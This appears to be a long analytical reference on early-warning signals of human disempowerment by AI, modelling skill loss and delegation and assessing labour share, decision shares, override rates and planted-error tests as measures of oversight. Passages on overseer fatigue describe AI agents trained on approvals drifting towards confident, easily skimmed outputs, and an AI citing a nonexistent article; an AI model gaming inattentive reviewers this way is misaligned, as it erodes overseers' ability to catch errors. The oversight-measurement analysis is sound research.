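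If reliance p stays fixed, skill has a single stable level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). An office whose contract gives the AI 80% of claims would see its skill fall to 0.11 without crossing a tipping point. Two stable outcomes, full skill without reliance and full reliance without skill, appear only when reliance responds to performance. The saddle between them lies at skill θ = q and reliance p = (1 − q)/(1 − q + Δq), which is 33% at q = 0.5 and only 5% at q = 0.9. The boundary between the two outcomes passes through the saddle and slopes upwards, since people with more skill can rely on AI more and still return to full skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI lowers this boundary at every level of skill.

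They also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI always ends up performing worse than they would have without it, even if the AI improved their results at first. That initial improvement can last longer when the AI is better. The quality of assisted work is therefore a poor warning variable, because it may look best while the boundary is moving closer.

Near full skill, reliance decays at the rate κ(1 − q)², which is 0.75 at q = 0.5 and 0.03 at q = 0.9. (The paper's proof swaps the rates for the two stable corners, but its general formula gives these values.) How much the decay slows as q rises depends on the choice to square the errors. Huang and Vishnoi also consider other powers, and if the error were (1 − θ) to the power z, the rate would be κ(1 − q)^z. At q = 0.9, it would be 0.3 for z = 1 and 0.003 for z = 3, according to a calculation for this reference. In each case,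 reliance decays more slowly as AI approaches perfection, but the equations don't establish how slow the decay should be at any given distance from it.

With no reliance on AI, the remaining skill gap in this model, x = 1 − θ, shrinks at a rate of about x², so it closes more slowly as it gets smaller. A gap of 10% takes about 11 units of time to halve and a gap of 1% takes about 100, again as calculated for this reference. AI skill doesn't affect this result. High autocorrelation in the skill of good staff would therefore look like critical slowing down even if AI were useless, making it a constant false alarm. The slowing comes from the factor 1 − θ, which the paper describes as a mathematical choice to keep skill within bounds, combined with learning that weakens as errors become rarer.

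### When people keep trying AI

In both models, the variable that slows is zero in the high-skill state, so its autocorrelation can't be measured there. Delegation can't fall below zero, and in Huang and Vishnoi's noisy version the random changes in reliance are multiplied by p(1 − p), so they vanish in that state too.

In a real office somebody always tries the AI. Suppose people who are doing their own work start delegating at a small constant rate u, and add this to the model of Park and his co-authors. Suppose also that skill adjusts fast, so that capability is always at the level 1 − (β/α)D that fits current delegation. For small D the two equations then reduce to one:

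dD/dt = u − aD + cD².

Here a = γ(1 − K) + u is the pull back towards unaided work, which weakens as AI improves. The constant c, roughly γβ/α + δ, is the strength of the feedback through lost skill and social pressure. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives a stable share and a boundary,

D = (a ± √(a² − 4uc)) / 2c,

with the minus sign for the stable share. Its recovery rate is √(a² − 4uc). The tipping point is now a fold, at a = 2√(uc).

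The table, calculated for this reference, uses u = 0.01 and c = 1, so the stable state disappears at a = 0.2. The last column drops the assumption that skill changes quickly. It gives the slowest recovery rate when skill returns at only 0.05 per unit of time (α = β = 0.05 and γ = δ = 0.5).

| Pull back a | Delegation share | Boundary | Recovery rate, fast skill | Slowest recovery rate, slow skill |
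|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 48% | 0.46 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.041 |
| 0.205 | 8% | 12.5% | 0.045 | 0.019 |

In this version, the recovery rate of delegation is a far better warning than its amount. The stable share never exceeds 10% before it disappears, so the level looks harmless throughout. An office at 8% delegation would seem to be in control, but a temporary rise would take ten times as long to fade as it did at 2%, and a jump to 13% would not fade at all.

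When skill changes slowly, the equilibria stay the same but the signal is weaker. The slowest recovery rate falls by a factor of about 2.5 instead of ten, because skill was already slowing recovery from the start. The slow direction also shifts from skill toward delegation. For each unit of lost skill, it contains 0.025 units of delegation at a = 0.5, 0.6 units at a = 0.205, and one unit at the tipping point. Unlike in the version without u, shocks to skill also matter, because there is now some delegation for a loss of skill to increase. With these numbers, losing a unit of skill at the tipping point pushes the system along the slow direction as much as adding a unit of delegation does. If skill takes years to rebuild, the office may therefore need to watch both variables.

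*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes workers who copy others who earn more and occasionally switch at random between unaided and AI-assisted work, at a constant rate much like u. Unaided work by a fully skilled person is worth 1. When the value of AI-assisted work rises slowly, the population stays with unaided work until that value reaches 0.925, still below that of a fully skilled worker, and then jumps to AI-assisted work. It returns only if the value falls to 0.325. The levels of adoption and skill give little warning of the jump. According to a calculation made for this reference from the paper's equations, AI adoption is about 5% and average skill about 95% just before the jump, while afterwards adoption is above 99% and hardly any skill is left.

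Frigerio and colleagues also found a limit to the assumption that skill adapts quickly. Their simpler equations use the population's average skill, but in simulations that track each worker's skill separately, those who still work unaided stay good at it. Other people's loss of skill then does less to make AI attractive. When skills adapt as fast as workers change their way of working, the range with two stable states shrinks from 0.33–0.92 to 0.79–0.96. When skills adapt nearly three times as fast, that range disappears, and so does the tipping point. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) still finds two stable states from skill erosion alone. In that model, as more people use AI, a larger share of the remaining unaided workers have only recently stopped using it and are out of practice.

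The single equation with fast skill therefore suits an office where everyone has the same skill and a manager sets delegation for all of them. It suits a profession of independent workers less well, where a falling average could hide a split between experts and people who can't work without AI.

### Models in which skill is what slows

The result depends on letting people adjust their delegation. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) includes a case that holds people's own exploration fixed and tracks only their adaptive capacity, z. Exploration builds capacity in proportion to a power of z times 1 − z, and lack of exploration reduces it in proportion to z. More AI assistance means less exploration, and beyond a critical intensity of assistance, capacity no longer has a stable positive level.

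Capacity is the only variable here, so it must be the one that slows. If the power is 2, the recovery rate contains the factor z(2z − 1), as calculated for this reference, and reaches zero at z = 0.5. People would therefore lose half their capacity before the tipping point. Someone who tested them regularly would notice this decline, perhaps long before the fluctuations changed. The delegation share above, in contrast, barely moved.

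*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) also places the slowing in human abilities. It tracks reasoning in unfamiliar situations and accumulated knowledge, and assumes that AI capability adjusts fast enough to keep up with both. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, the stable state can vanish in a fold, and the slow direction must then combine the two abilities. A different choice of signs produces lasting oscillations instead. The paper presents irreversible decline as a hypothesis, since studies of AI use have so far measured mainly short-term effects.

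Which of these models better fits a real office depends on who makes delegation decisions and how often. If staff choose case by case and respond to results, delegation is a state variable and can slow. If a ministry fixes the level of delegation for five years, delegation is the driving condition during that time, and only skill can respond.

### Crossing the boundary without any slowing

*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes several mechanisms of tipping, of which the loss of a stable state is only one. The delegation models contain at least one other. In Huang and Vishnoi's default case, with the AI's skill left at 0.5, the high-skill state remains stable, and reliance near it keeps recovering at 0.75. Suppose a contract imposes 80% reliance until the staff's skill has dropped below 0.5. When the contract ends and they can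 choose again, the AI outperforms them and their reliance is above the boundary, which at that level of skill is at most a third. They go on delegating and lose the rest of their skill. Neither skill nor reliance slows down beforehand, because the stable state never weakens.

The simulated collapse at K = 0.85 is partly of this kind. At that point delegation still recovers at a rate of 0.075 and capability at 0.05, neither of which is close to zero. The agents collapse because they start on the wrong side of the boundary or because chance carries them over it. Rapid progress in AI can also move the boundary past a learner. When Huang and Vishnoi let q rise over time, a learner who would have kept their skill with the older AI can end up on the wrong side.

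The warning also requires a system that has settled near a stable state, and an office still introducing AI hasn't. Its delegation share may be rising because the stable share is rising or because the office has crossed the boundary, and the two cases can look alike in the early months. Telling them apart requires knowing the staff's skill, which submitted work doesn't reveal if people delegate whatever they find hard. Huang and Vishnoi propose measuring it with randomly chosen tasks done without AI.

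### Beliefs and knowledge instead of skill

A different variable slows in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which models the shared beliefs of one AI and N − 1 users who all estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI learns from the users' beliefs with trust λ₁, and they learn from its answers with trust λ₂. Users treat those answers as independent evidence, but the answers partly repeat what the users have said, so they count their own opinions twice. Everyone converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, but the group becomes certain of something false if it is above 1. With 100 users, this happens if both levels of trust exceed 0.1.

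According to a calculation made for this reference from their equations, each round of exchange shrinks a disturbance to the shared belief, weighted by confidence, to √((N − 1)λ₁λ₂) of its size. That is 71% when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 0.5 and 95% when it is 0.9. At 1, the disturbance no longer shrinks. The belief shared by the AI and its users is therefore the variable that slows. Differences among users that cancel out in the average never reach the AI, so they don't contribute to the slowing.

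Qiu and colleagues use loss of diversity as their measure of lock-in. In real conversations with GPT models, they found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' concepts after some new versions came out, and increases in other cases. Low diversity may well show that lock-in has happened. By the calculation above, diversity, like the strength of the Atlantic circulation, would be less useful as an early warning.

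*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human cognition, data quality and the capability of AI models trained on that data. It reports a transcritical bifurcation at a critical level of cognitive offloading, beyond which knowledge degenerates. The equations as printed don't contain one. Such a bifurcation requires two states that exchange stability, but with offloading fixed at any level above zero, all three equations are linear and the system has exactly one stable state, according to a check made for this reference. The paper places the critical level where the curve of data quality against offloading changes most sharply, but a smooth curve can also have such a point. Cognition in the model recovers at a rate proportional to offloading, so it would return to its stable level faster as people relied more on AI, though that level would be lower.

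## Would labour share or the share of decisions carry the signal?

In the models where people adjust their own use of AI, delegation is the variable that slows, so a useful measure has to change with it. Labour share, the part of national income paid for work, should fall as AI takes over paid tasks. The share of decisions made by people rather than AI tracks delegation more closely, because it is what remains after delegation. This makes it the better candidate, provided it records who really determined each outcome. Labour share has better historical data, with quarterly figures going back to 1947.

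The same four tests apply to labour share and the share of decisions. The measure has to change when the system moves in the direction from which it recovers most slowly. It should have little unrelated noise, or the noise will hide the signal. New figures have to arrive often enough to show a recovery while the driving condition is still roughly constant. The measure's meaning also has to stay the same, since a change in what people count can look like a change in the system.

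### Proposed measures and existing trackers

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems they discuss.

| System | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | labour share; AI's share of output, as a category separate from labour and capital; fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised spending by AI; distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
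| Culture | share of widely consumed content made mainly by people; number and depth of relationships between people and AI; changes in how culture is passed on; AI's ability to move people, persuade them or create ideologies |
| State | complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it; AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and security services; how far democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes |

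Nearly all of these are levels, which measure how much AI does or how good it is at something. A level can look harmless right up to a tipping point, like the delegation share of 8% in the previous section. It can still show slowing if someone records it often enough, but few of these have long records. Complexity of legislation is an exception, because old laws survive and researchers can score them now. The influence of democratic mechanisms comes closest to what people care about, but elections provide a reading only every few years. The paper also calls for early warning indicators of feedback loops between the systems, but doesn't name any.

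The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to collect indicators of this kind for economic, cultural and social systems. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed its thesis in an August 2025 interview. Wilbin's summary lists several emerging projects, including a Gradual Disempowerment Index intended to measure the loss of human agency over time. Such an index would be convenient for reporting but could weaken a warning from any one component. If it averaged ten equally noisy, unrelated components and the variance of one rose tenfold, the variance of the index would less than double.

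### What labour share measures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines labour share as the percentage of output paid to workers as compensation. *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the Bureau's latest percentage, which is the lowest since the series began. In the third quarter, the index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series fell another 0.7%, or about 0.35 percentage points. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the series from its high of 66.2% at the end of 1960. Since 2010, the share has mostly been between 54% and 57%.

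Other definitions of labour share give different levels. Employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 may be the first year since 1929 with a share below half. Kulveit and colleagues cite a dataset in which the US share has stayed around 60% for over a century. The gap between these definitions is about as large as the whole decline since the 1980s, when the Bureau's series averaged 62.4% (Scheid, 2026).

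The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) includes wages, benefits and employers' contributions in the compensation part of the ratio. The output part covers businesses outside farming, about 76% of the economy, and excludes general government, so the benefits office, courts and ministries aren't counted.

Self-employed people don't pay themselves a separate wage, so the Bureau assumes that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. If a consultant used AI to finish the same projects in half the hours, her estimated labour income would halve, even though she would still choose the clients, run the projects and keep the money.

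Labour share figures are also revised after publication. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was initially 54.1% (Hiring Lab) and fell to 53.7% a month later (Quartz (2026)). Revision can also reverse the direction of a change. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics index showed a fall of 0.1% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, but the November data show a rise of 0.4% between the same two quarters. Anyone looking for critical slowing down relies on these small movements, and would have to check whether a signal in the revised series was present in the figures available at the time.

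### Why it should follow delegation

A simple model connects labour share to the tasks people do. Suppose that production requires many tasks and that buyers always spend the same amount on each. People do a fraction 1 − D of the tasks, and AI does the rest, earning money for its owners. If a fraction m of all income goes to the owners of everything else, such as buildings, machines and brands, then

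labour share = (1 − m)(1 − D).

If D were 5%, the current US figure would imply that m is 0.44, and each additional percentage point of delegation would lower labour share by 0.56 points. Labour share would then pass the first test, because it would change as delegation changed.

The weak assumption is the equal spending, because AI also makes its tasks cheaper. Let c be the cost of a task done by AI relative to the same task done by a person, and let σ describe how strongly buyers shift towards whatever gets cheaper. Spending on a task is then proportional to its cost raised to the power 1 − σ. Leaving m aside,

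labour share = (1 − D) / [(1 − D) + D · c^(1 − σ)].

With half of all tasks delegated and AI ten times cheaper than people, this gives a labour share of 76% for σ = 0.5, 50% for σ = 1 and 9% for σ = 2. When σ is small, the tasks depend on one another, and spending shifts to the ones that are still expensive. At σ = 0.5, delegation could rise from 50% to 90% without changing labour share if the cost of AI fell from a tenth of the human cost to about 1/810.

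In that example, however, the fluctuations in labour share would grow. One extra point of delegation lowers labour share by 0.7 points at 50% delegation and by 2 points at 90%. Chance variation in delegation would therefore produce nearly eight times as much variance in labour share at 90% as at 50%, even if delegation recovered just as quickly as before. An analyst who looked only at the variance would take this for a warning, although autocorrelation would not rise. These figures come from calculations for this reference.

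### When labour share misleads

Labour share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the second quarter of 2026, by the Bureau's first estimates, unit labour costs rose at an annual rate of 1.3% and prices at 7.0%, so labour share fell at an annual rate of about 5.3%. Hours worked rose slightly in the same quarter. Labour share reached a record low because prices rose much faster than unit labour costs, and this low does not by itself show that work is passing from people to AI.

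The longer decline also has several possible causes. Barr, an official at the US Federal Reserve, names technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Part of the fall reflects changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital, though Barr says a downward trend remains after adjusting for this. GDN Online adds the move of manufacturing to countries with lower wages. The decline began in 2001, long before current AI. The labour share alone can't show whether AI contributed to the recent drop. Scheid credits increased AI adoption with at least part of it, but the economist Gregory Daco says the productivity gains so far predate AI, according to Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*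 (2026).

Even if AI did cause labour share to fall, people might not lose influence. Those who own the companies that use AI could receive its profits, appoint the managers and decide what the companies do. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still benefit as owners, or through redistribution, while labour share tends towards zero, but expect their role in economic decisions to shrink anyway. Duvenaud draws a comparison with the English aristocracy, which owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and mostly failed to share in the new wealth. He doesn't regard this as conclusive, and thinks people could plausibly go on receiving a small share indefinitely. A labour share near zero therefore wouldn't show whether owners had kept control.

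The opposite error is also possible. An insurance company might keep all its claims assessors at full pay because the law requires a qualified person to sign every decision. If the assessors used to investigate claims and now sign what an AI has decided, they have lost most of their influence. But the company's payroll has not changed, so its labour share would give no sign of the loss, before or after it happened.

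### How much ordinary variation hides

Labour share moves a lot in ordinary times. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from March 2026, it rose at an annual rate of 3.9% in the first quarter of 2025, then fell at annual rates of 4.6% in the second and 5.6% in the third. A calculation for this reference combined three releases of the index, including Bureau of Labor Statistics values from 2023 and 2024. In the combined data, the quarterly changes have a standard deviation of about 0.8% of the level, or 0.4 percentage points. The level varies by about 0.5 points around a straight trend line.

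Business cycles add slower swings to labour share. When a recession starts, output often falls faster than payrolls, so labour share rises for a while, then drops as output recovers. These swings last for years and raise autocorrelation, as critical slowing down does. Labour share has ranged from 54% to 57% since 2010, which gives an idea of their size, though that range also includes the long-run trend.

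In the model of the office where somebody always tries the AI, the recovery rate of delegation fell tenfold by the time the driving condition had covered 98% of the distance to the tipping point. That would raise the variance of delegation tenfold. If the 0.5 points are masking, and delegation across all businesses normally varies by 0.1 points because most changes in individual firms cancel out, the variance of labour share would rise by only 11%. By the criterion used earlier for the office, telling that rise apart from chance would take about 2,800 quarterly figures before the change and as many after it, but the whole series since 1947 has 319. If delegation varied by 0.3 points instead, the variance of labour share would rise by 91%, and 78 figures, or almost 20 years, would be enough. No one has measured how much delegation varies, so the number of figures needed could be anywhere in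 this range or outside it.

### Three figures in eight months

The driving condition would change sooner than that. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup. There are three labour share figures for that period, one for each of the first three quarters, and the Bureau will probably revise all of them.

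Even with weekly figures, the office could detect a halving of its recovery rate only if the driving condition stayed nearly constant for about 113 weeks. With quarterly readings, the same criterion requires windows of 69 readings, or 17 years, because so much happens between them. Autocorrelation works no better at this frequency. If delegation recovers at 0.46 per week, a disturbance has vanished by the next quarter and the autocorrelation is practically zero. At 0.15 per week, when delegation has already covered 83% of the distance to the tipping point, the autocorrelation is still only 0.14.

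Adoption may move much more slowly than test scores, which aren't the driving condition itself. Employers care whether AI can do a particular job at an acceptable price, and firms take time to change contracts and routines. But adoption would have to move at least ten times more slowly than the scores before a quarterly series this noisy could show anything useful.

### Formal and effective decisions

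A record of decisions avoids many of these problems, since an office can produce it every day from its own files. Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 claims a week. The AI decides 800 on its own and passes 200 to staff with a recommendation. Staff sign 150 of these without looking into the claim. They formally make 20% of the decisions, because their names are on 200 of them, but effectively make only 5%, if we count only decisions where the outcome depended on the person's own judgement.

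The formal and effective shares of decisions can differ widely. If a new law required a human signature on every claim, the formal share would jump to 100%, but the effective share might stay at 5%. Duvenaud asks how kings who once owned everything and held absolute power became figureheads. If every law requires the king's signature, his formal share is 100% both before and after he loses his power. Duvenaud also expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI systems, though he thinks this could make them better at representing voters in the short run. Good politicians already rely on human advisers, and such reliance becomes a loss of influence only when the politician could no longer reach, or act on, a different conclusion.

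The formal share therefore fails the first test wherever a rule or contract fixes it. The effective share passes if staff adjust their reliance on AI from week to week, because it then falls by one point for each point of delegation. It does less well if skill is slow to rebuild. In that case, the slow direction far from the tipping point is almost entirely skill, and even a perfect record of decisions would detect little of it.

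Measuring effective decisions takes more work than counting signatures. An office could log whether the person opened the supporting documents before signing, but people can open files without reading them. It could also have auditors work out who determined the outcome in a random sample of claims. If the true human share is 20%, an audit of 100 claims typically misses it by 4 percentage points, and one of 1,000 claims by 1.3 points. These errors are unrelated from week to week, so they add variance unrelated to delegation and lower autocorrelation. A small audit would therefore mask the signal, much as business conditions do in labour share.

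### What counts as one decision

A benefit claim can be counted as one decision or several, such as whether the applicant's identity is genuine, whether the person qualifies, how much to pay and from what date. If staff determine only who qualifies, they have made one decision out of four, or the only one that matters. How decisions are counted also affects comparisons over time. If staff made 200 decisions and an AI system made 800, the human share would be 20%. If a new version of the system then checked each claim in 20 logged steps, its 800 decisions would become 16,000 and the human share would drop to 1.2%, even though no person had lost any influence.

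How decisions are weighted matters as much as the unit used to count them. Suppose that in a year AI decides 9,500 routine claims worth $5,000 each, and people decide 500 difficult ones worth $20,000 each. The human share is 5% by number and 17% by value. Neither figure includes the decision about how strictly to apply the rules, which affects all 10,000 claims. Influence need not be proportional to the number of decisions or their value.

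Changes in the mix of cases also add noise. If a factory closes and the office receives 1,600 routine claims in a week instead of 800, the human share falls from 20% to 11%, although AI handles the same kinds of claims as before. The share returns to 20% when the number of routine claims falls back to normal. An analyst could mistake this for a healthy recovery from a shock to delegation, but it doesn't measure how fast delegation itself recovers.

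### Evidence from conversations with AI

Anthropic's Economic Index comes close to a public measure of delegation. It sorts samples of the use of its Claude models into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works on it together with the AI. The September 2025 report covered about a million conversations in the chat app and a million records of business use through the programming interface. Automation accounted for about half of the conversations and 77% of the business records. The combined share depends on the mix of the two, and would be about 64% if they were equally common and 74% if there were nine business uses for each conversation in the app.

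These figures cover only work that people bring to Claude, not work done without AI or with competitors' models, so they are not a share of all tasks or decisions. The categories also don't match the distinction between formal and effective influence. If a manager discusses with Claude whether to dismiss an employee and then does what it suggests, that counts as augmentation. Having Claude reformat a letter counts as automation, though no important decision has passed to AI. A shift from augmentation to automation could reflect growing trust, better models or new customers with different work. The index comes out only a few times a year and covers a changing set of users, so it can't show how quickly delegation returns to normal after a disturbance.

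### The four tests applied

| Test | Labour share | Formal share of decisions | Effective share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves along the slow direction | indirectly, and less reliably as AI gets cheaper | no, if a rule or contract fixes it | yes, if people can adjust delegation |
| Other noise | prices, profits, bargaining power, business cycles | mix of cases | mix of cases, audit errors |
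| Frequency | quarterly, with later revisions | daily, from office files | as often as someone audits |
| Stable meaning | stable definition, unstable link to influence | changes with the unit of counting | changes with the unit and with the auditors' judgement |

A method from price statistics could improve the last column. To measure inflation, statisticians price a fixed basket of goods, so that the index doesn't move just because people buy more of one thing this month. An office could likewise use a fixed list of decision types, each with a fixed weight, and audit the same number of each type every week. The measure would then stay the same if routine claims surged or a new version of the software logged more steps. The list should include rare decisions that affect many cases, such as rule changes, even though they happen too seldom to contribute to a weekly signal. The office would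 also have to update the list as the work changed, and figures from before and after an update would not be comparable. With AI systems changing as fast as they do now, it might have to revise the list before it had collected the two years of data it needs.

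## Would override rates or fallback capacity carry it?

Audits of who really decided each claim are expensive. The override rate, the fraction of AI outputs or actions that a person rejects, changes or stops, looks like a cheap substitute, because the office's software records overrides anyway. But it depends on the AI as much as on the people. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the chance that a person catches an error, and f the chance that a person needlessly overrides a correct output. The override rate is then

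o = e·d + (1 − e)·f.

Suppose staff in the benefits office review 1,000 AI decisions a week and f is 1%. They override 8.9% of the decisions at first and 2.6% a year later. The table, calculated for this reference, gives two possible reasons for the drop.

| | AI errors (e) | Catch rate (d) | Override rate (o) | Wrong decisions that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 8.9% | 20 |
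| Later, if the AI has improved | 2% | 80% | 2.6% | 4 |
| Later, if staff check less | 10% | 17% | 2.6% | 83 |

The override rate falls to the same level whether the AI has improved or staff have largely stopped checking. The fall is harmless in the first case, but in the second, staff have lost control of the outcome and four times as many wrong decisions reach claimants.

The override rate also becomes less informative about people as AI improves. When the AI makes 10% errors, a fall of 10 points in the catch rate lowers the override rate by 1 point. At 2% errors, the same fall lowers it by only 0.2 points, while chance alone moves a weekly rate based on 1,000 decisions by about 0.5 points. The errors that remain as AI improves may also be the hardest to spot, in which case the catch rate would fall even if staff were as careful as before.

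### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Records of real use are similarly ambiguous. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, oversee it less if judged by approvals but more if judged by interruptions. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

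The two measures give different results because people change how they intervene. New users see each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This change could explain the whole rise in interruptions, even if nobody became more watchful. Suppose a new user stops the agent in 9% of turns, refusing an action at the approval prompt in 4% and interrupting in 5%. If that user turns the prompts off and still objects just as often, interruptions rise to 9%.

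Anthropic sees the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring but acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Not every interruption is a caught error. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to take the next step themselves. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start from those who gave up.

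Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer errors would explain the fall, but less careful checking could have contributed. Claude Code can also lower the override rate by asking questions, because this prevents mistakes that people would otherwise have to override. It asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

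### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

To separate the catch rate from the error rate, someone has to know which outputs are wrong. An office can put decisions with known mistakes into the queue, count how many the staff catch, and intercept the rest before they do harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for banks, along with recording how long people take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject it. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the scheme rates the agent as more autonomous, even though its settings still require approval.

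Including correct decisions in the same test also measures how often people override the AI needlessly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they overrode an AI with 10% errors at those rates, the override rate would be 13.4%, and two thirds of the overrides would be needless. If they stopped catching errors altogether, the override rate would fall only to 9%. The experts also caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest, so catch rates can be compared over time only if the planted errors stay equally hard to catch.

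People can raise their catch rate simply by objecting more often. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend an index from signal detection theory,

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f),

where z turns a share into the matching position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 3.2 for the office at first and 1.4 after staff have stopped checking carefully. For the experts in *EduPanel* it is 1.1, so by this index the inattentive staff separate right from wrong slightly better than experts who catch far more errors but object ten times as often to correct outputs. These three values are calculations for this reference. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the index has a standard error of about 0.25 in a typical example of Gan and Gan's, which is enough to detect a collapse in checking but not a small decline.

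Ordinary records give a rougher estimate of the catch rate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes logging whether people find each defect during review, afterwards, or only once the product is in use. The share found during review approximates the catch rate but overstates it, because it leaves out errors nobody has found yet.

Where AI systems also check the work, a test has to separate their contribution from people's. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all the work of AI agents and measuring the share that neither AI monitors nor people notice. That measure suits a company that wants to know whether flaws get through, but it is less suitable for tracking human influence. If the monitors caught 95% of flaws, a fall in people's catch rate from 80% to 17% would raise the unnoticed share only from 1% to about 4%.

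Review times can be recorded for every decision without planting errors. Someone who approves a long file in ten seconds can't have read it, but a shorter review is not always a worse one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which a new display helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Confidence is also a poor measure of review quality. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of faults.

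### How overseeing wears people down

The catch rate can fall even if neither the AI nor the rules change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more steps than anyone can follow. People who keep approving them tire and start taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over months, they also lose the practice that made them able to judge the work.

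Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as evidence of success and use them to train the next version of the system. If tired people approve whatever reads well, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely. They base this argument on earlier research and have not measured the loop. If it exists, the catch rate is part of it and could itself slow down.

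Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described a faster loop. Repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. One participant said that discovering an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". So fewer errors mean fewer reminders to check, and people who check less notice fewer of the errors that remain.

### How quickly people start checking again

A small model, made up for this reference, shows how that loop could slow down. Suppose each error that people notice prompts them to check more, and that checking otherwise fades. With time in weeks,

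rate of change of d = 10·e·d·(1 − d) − 0.2·d.

The catch rate settles at 1 − 0.02/e, and small deviations from that level die away at the rate 10e − 0.2.

| AI errors | Catch rate | Recovery rate per week | Override rate | Wrong decisions that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.8 | 8.9% | 20 |
| 4% | 50% | 0.2 | 3.0% | 20 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 0.05 | 1.5% | 20 |

In this model, people relax by exactly as much as the AI improves, so the number of wrong decisions that get through stays the same. An office that looked only at results would not notice the recovery rate falling by a factor of 16. At a 2% error rate, checking gradually falls to zero. It would return if the AI got worse, so this loop alone doesn't make the loss irreversible, but it could return late. If people were catching only 0.1% of errors when the AI's error rate went back to 10%, it would take about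 eight weeks for them to catch 40%.

The time people take to resume checking is closer to a recovery rate than the override rate is, because it measures a return after a disturbance. Suppose the catch rate has slipped to 40% when an update raises AI errors from 2% to 10%. The override rate immediately jumps from 1.8% to 4.9%, even though nobody is checking more carefully. Planted errors would measure the catch rate directly as it recovered over the following weeks. With 20 planted errors a week, each reading would be off by about 10 percentage points, which is accurate enough to distinguish a recovery that reaches its halfway point in one week from one that takes seven.

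Even so, this speed can differ from the recovery rate that matters for a warning. A worse AI gives people more reason to check, so they may respond quickly to it even if recovery was slow under the better AI. In the model, they return at a rate of 0.8 whenever errors reach 10%, whatever the error rate was before. A fault that the supplier soon repairs would be more informative. People would check more than usual for a while, and the time this extra care takes to fade would show the recovery rate under normal conditions. Its half-life is about six days at 10% errors and 14 weeks at 2.5%. Extra care that lasts unusually long could be a warning sign, though a manager would probably welcome it.

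Planted errors can also act as reminders, so frequent tests may keep people more alert than usual. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff. People who know their score affects their job may learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

### Does skill fade when AI does the work?

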